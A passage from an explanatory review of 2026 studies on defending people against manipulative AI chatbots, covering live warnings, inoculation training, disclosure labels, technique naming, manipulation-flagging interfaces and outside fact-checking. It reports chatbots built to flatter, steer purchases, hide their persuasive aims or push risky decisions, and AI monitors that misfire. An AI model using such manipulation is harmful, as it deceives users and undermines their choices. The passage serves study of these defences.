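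The results don't show that people reasoned better. The warden often told users what to do, as in "Stick to your calculations on Expected Value", so some may have deferred to the warden instead of the other AI. Those users could then be misled when the warden was wrong.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) compared live warnings with advance training. Its 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with a chatbot that, at ten fixed points, used manipulative tactics such as flattery or describing one product much more warmly than another. The live warnings came from a cartoon dog that barked when a separate model detected a tactic.

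| Help | Followed the chatbot's steering |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing on the tactics beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of a tactic | 59.3% |
| Live warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Live warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warning clearly reduced how often people followed the chatbot. Requiring a reply did not help further, perhaps because people could type any word and move on. With only 30 people in each group, though, the differences between the four kinds of help could be due to chance.

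The warnings seem to have changed people's choices without making them better at recognising tactics. All participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. By the researchers' count, innocent messages triggered a warning about four times in 28 replies, but they don't report what people did after these false warnings. They cite an earlier experiment in which monitors' mistakes turned people away from accurate content.

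### Warnings and training in advance

In 1961 the psychologist William McGuire compared preparing people for persuasion to vaccination, proposing that people who first meet a weakened form of an argument develop defences against the full version. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes how later researchers applied this idea to misinformation, including through 90-second videos about manipulation techniques, which about 5.4 million YouTube users saw before other videos. The paper proposes that people should learn about AI in a similar way, by experiencing its failures as well as reading about them.

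The evidence from ordinary media is fairly encouraging. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, in which inoculation improved discernment without making people distrust everything. They cite another five studies in which people learned to recognise emotional manipulation but became no better at telling true content from false unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Most of this research used static material such as social media posts, whereas a chatbot can change its approach when one fails, and its manipulative messages come mixed with helpful ones.

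A simple warning takes much less time than training. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that was told to persuade them. The chatbot moved people who saw no notice by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent AI label, modelled on European Union rules that took effect in August 2026, made no difference, and people who saw it moved by 13.1 points. People who saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its goal, moved by only 6.3 points.

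The label probably failed because at least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI. Those who saw the instructions reported more counterarguing, which fits the idea that people hold back objections partly because they don't realise that someone is trying to persuade them. But they reported this after giving their final view of the policy, so they may have recalled more objections because they had resisted persuasion.

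Even a general warning can help people resist AI persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, such warnings reduced attitude change by about 48%. The absolute effects were small, at 1.8 points in the first experiment and a little over 3 points in the second. Telling people which side the AI would argue for had no detectable extra benefit.

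Other warnings have had little effect. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), shoppers learned that a chatbot would promote some products and saw "Sponsored" labels beside them. The chatbot's success rate fell by only 5.7 points, to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. The paper suggests that people noticed the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" failed. The more successful warnings told people that the AI might be trying to change their minds, while these were about sponsored products or the AI's general tendency to make mistakes.

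Neither of the successful studies tested whether people became better at telling good arguments from bad ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr instructed their chatbot to use facts and evidence, so their disclosure may have weakened good arguments as much as bad ones. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI, but people can trust AI in general and still dismiss everything it says in one conversation. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment shows that warnings can make people resist good arguments, because their warning about political bias made people less willing to give up economic misconceptions when the AI was right.

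### Naming the technique

A more specific defence is to identify the trick in an argument. In 2019, the psychologists Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch published six experiments that tested this against science denial. Audiences followed a discussion in which someone argued against the scientific view, for example on vaccination. An advocate for science gave the facts, exposed the denier's technique (such as demanding impossible certainty), or did both. Each reply alone reduced the denier's influence, and combining them worked no better.

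Spotting a flaw in an argument's reasoning can be faster than checking its facts. Suppose an AI makes the steel argument in a 294-word reply containing six factual claims, all true. A person could look up and answer each claim. Or they could notice that the argument offers a false choice between melted steel and some cause other than fire, and reply, "Steel doesn't have to melt for a building to fall."

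The times below are based on a reading speed of 240 words a minute, one minute for each search, and the writing speed of the elite debaters studied by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, who took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The debaters couldn't type until their partner had replied, so their pace includes time to think.

| Step | Claim by claim | Naming the false choice |
|---|---|---|
| Read the argument | 1 min 14 s | 1 min 14 s |
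| Search | 6 min for six claims | 1 min to check that steel weakens before it melts |
| Write a reply | 3 min 31 s for 120 words | 18 s for 10 words |
| Total | 10 min 45 s | 2 min 32 s |

Only the shorter method, looking for a false choice, fits into three minutes and finds the fault. But it would miss an invented temperature, which checking claims would expose. The calculation also assumes that the person spots the trick while reading, which may be the hardest part. An advocate in a public discussion can prepare for familiar techniques, and the audience only has to recognise a good answer. Someone alone with a chatbot has to come up with the answer and judge it, and the AI can produce another 294 words almost immediately.

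Software could spot manipulation for people. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked an AI for advice on subjects such as managing money. The AI had a hidden harmful aim, such as pushing them towards risky decisions. Some people used an interface that marked manipulative replies, named the tactic, explained how it might work on them, and identified the hidden aim it could serve. Their beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the AI's goal, compared with 15.3 points for people who saw no labels.

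The effect is large, but the interface revealed the AI's aims as well as its techniques, and revealing aims can reduce persuasion by itself. The AI was also manipulative in every conversation, so we can't tell from this experiment whether people would still have accepted good advice.

People rarely named techniques or motives themselves. Even with the labels on screen, they challenged the AI's motives in 4.6% of their messages and argued with its content in 28.4%. People who more often argued with the content moved slightly less towards the AI's goal, while challenging its motives had no clear relation to which way they moved. These are only correlations, since the researchers didn't tell anyone how to respond.

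The labels were also unusually reliable because they came from the AI's own plan for each message. An outside program would have to infer the tactics from the text. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics this way in 100 replies, two of the researchers agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model agreed with them barely more than expected by chance. Partly true arguments may be especially hard to label. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), judges who sorted persuaders' statements into categories agreed least about which were true but misleading (0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement).

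By the odds formula, a persuasive technique is a reason to doubt an argument only if bad arguments use it more often than good ones. Poungpeth and colleagues found at least one such technique in almost every ordinary chatbot reply, so users would learn almost nothing from an alert that appeared for any technique. A false choice is better evidence of a bad argument than an appeal to authority is, because a false choice is a fault in the reasoning, while an AI that correctly cites the scientific consensus is also appealing to authority.

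### Checking outside the chat

The usual advice is to check important claims outside the chat. Checking an encyclopedia would have exposed Claude's false claims about Luther's name in the live quiz by Liu and colleagues. Outside sources can also supply facts that an AI left out.

There is little direct evidence that the advice works in a live argument. Many experiments on AI persuasion either banned searching or didn't measure it. In the closest comparison, by Si and colleagues, people with search results avoided relying on ChatGPT's wrong explanations but were no more accurate overall. The researchers supplied the search results, though, so people didn't have to decide when to search or what to look for.

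People often don't check an AI's claims even when checking is easy. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' trip-planning task, the chatbot recommended a hotel that cost more and had lower Google ratings than a nearby alternative. Both hotels had links to their Google listings, yet half of the people who got no warning chose the worse one, compared with 13% of those who got a live warning they could dismiss. The researchers don't report how many people opened the links, so the warning may have led people to check or just made them avoid whatever the chatbot recommended. People who saw Smith and colleagues' labels asked the AI for sources or proof in only 1.1% of their messages.

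*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a study of 77 people who worked with a language model that gave them plausible misinformation. Those who accepted less of it read the task carefully first and looked for specific details, while those who accepted more of it often copied whole paragraphs. The careful people may have known more to begin with, so this doesn't prove that teaching everyone the same habits would help. A direct test would randomly assign some people to search before deciding, have the AI defend right and wrong answers equally often, and measure how long searching took.
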